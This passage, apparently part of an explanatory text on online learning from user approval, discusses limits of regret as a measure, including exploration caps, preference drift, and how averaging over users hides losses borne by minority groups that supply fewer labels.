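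This only partly fixes the omission. The limit applies to the total, so one person could still receive several bad answers in a row. It also assumes that the default keeps its 80% approval, which is doubtful when preferences drift. And a learner that explores less takes longer to detect that people want something else. The discounted learner with a memory of 100 rounds tried the inferior style in about 11% of rounds, more than twice what this limit would allow.

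Regret also doesn't measure how losses are distributed among users. Suppose that 1,000 users each ask 1,000 questions and total regret is 10,000. The total is the same whether each user loses 10 approvals or 20 users lose 500 each and the rest lose nothing. If 90% of users approve only of warm answers and 10% only of blunt ones, a learner that treats them as a single population has zero regret when it always answers warmly, even though the minority never approves.

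Fairness constraints can correct this by limiting each group's regret or by maximising the worst-off group's reward, but neither removes the shortage of data about small groups. If developers track groups separately, a group that changes as fast as the majority but provides an eighth as many labels has eight times the drift per label, and so loses twice as much per answer at the best window. To equalise the losses, developers would have to collect more labels from the smaller group, which asks more of its members, or accept worse answers for the majority.
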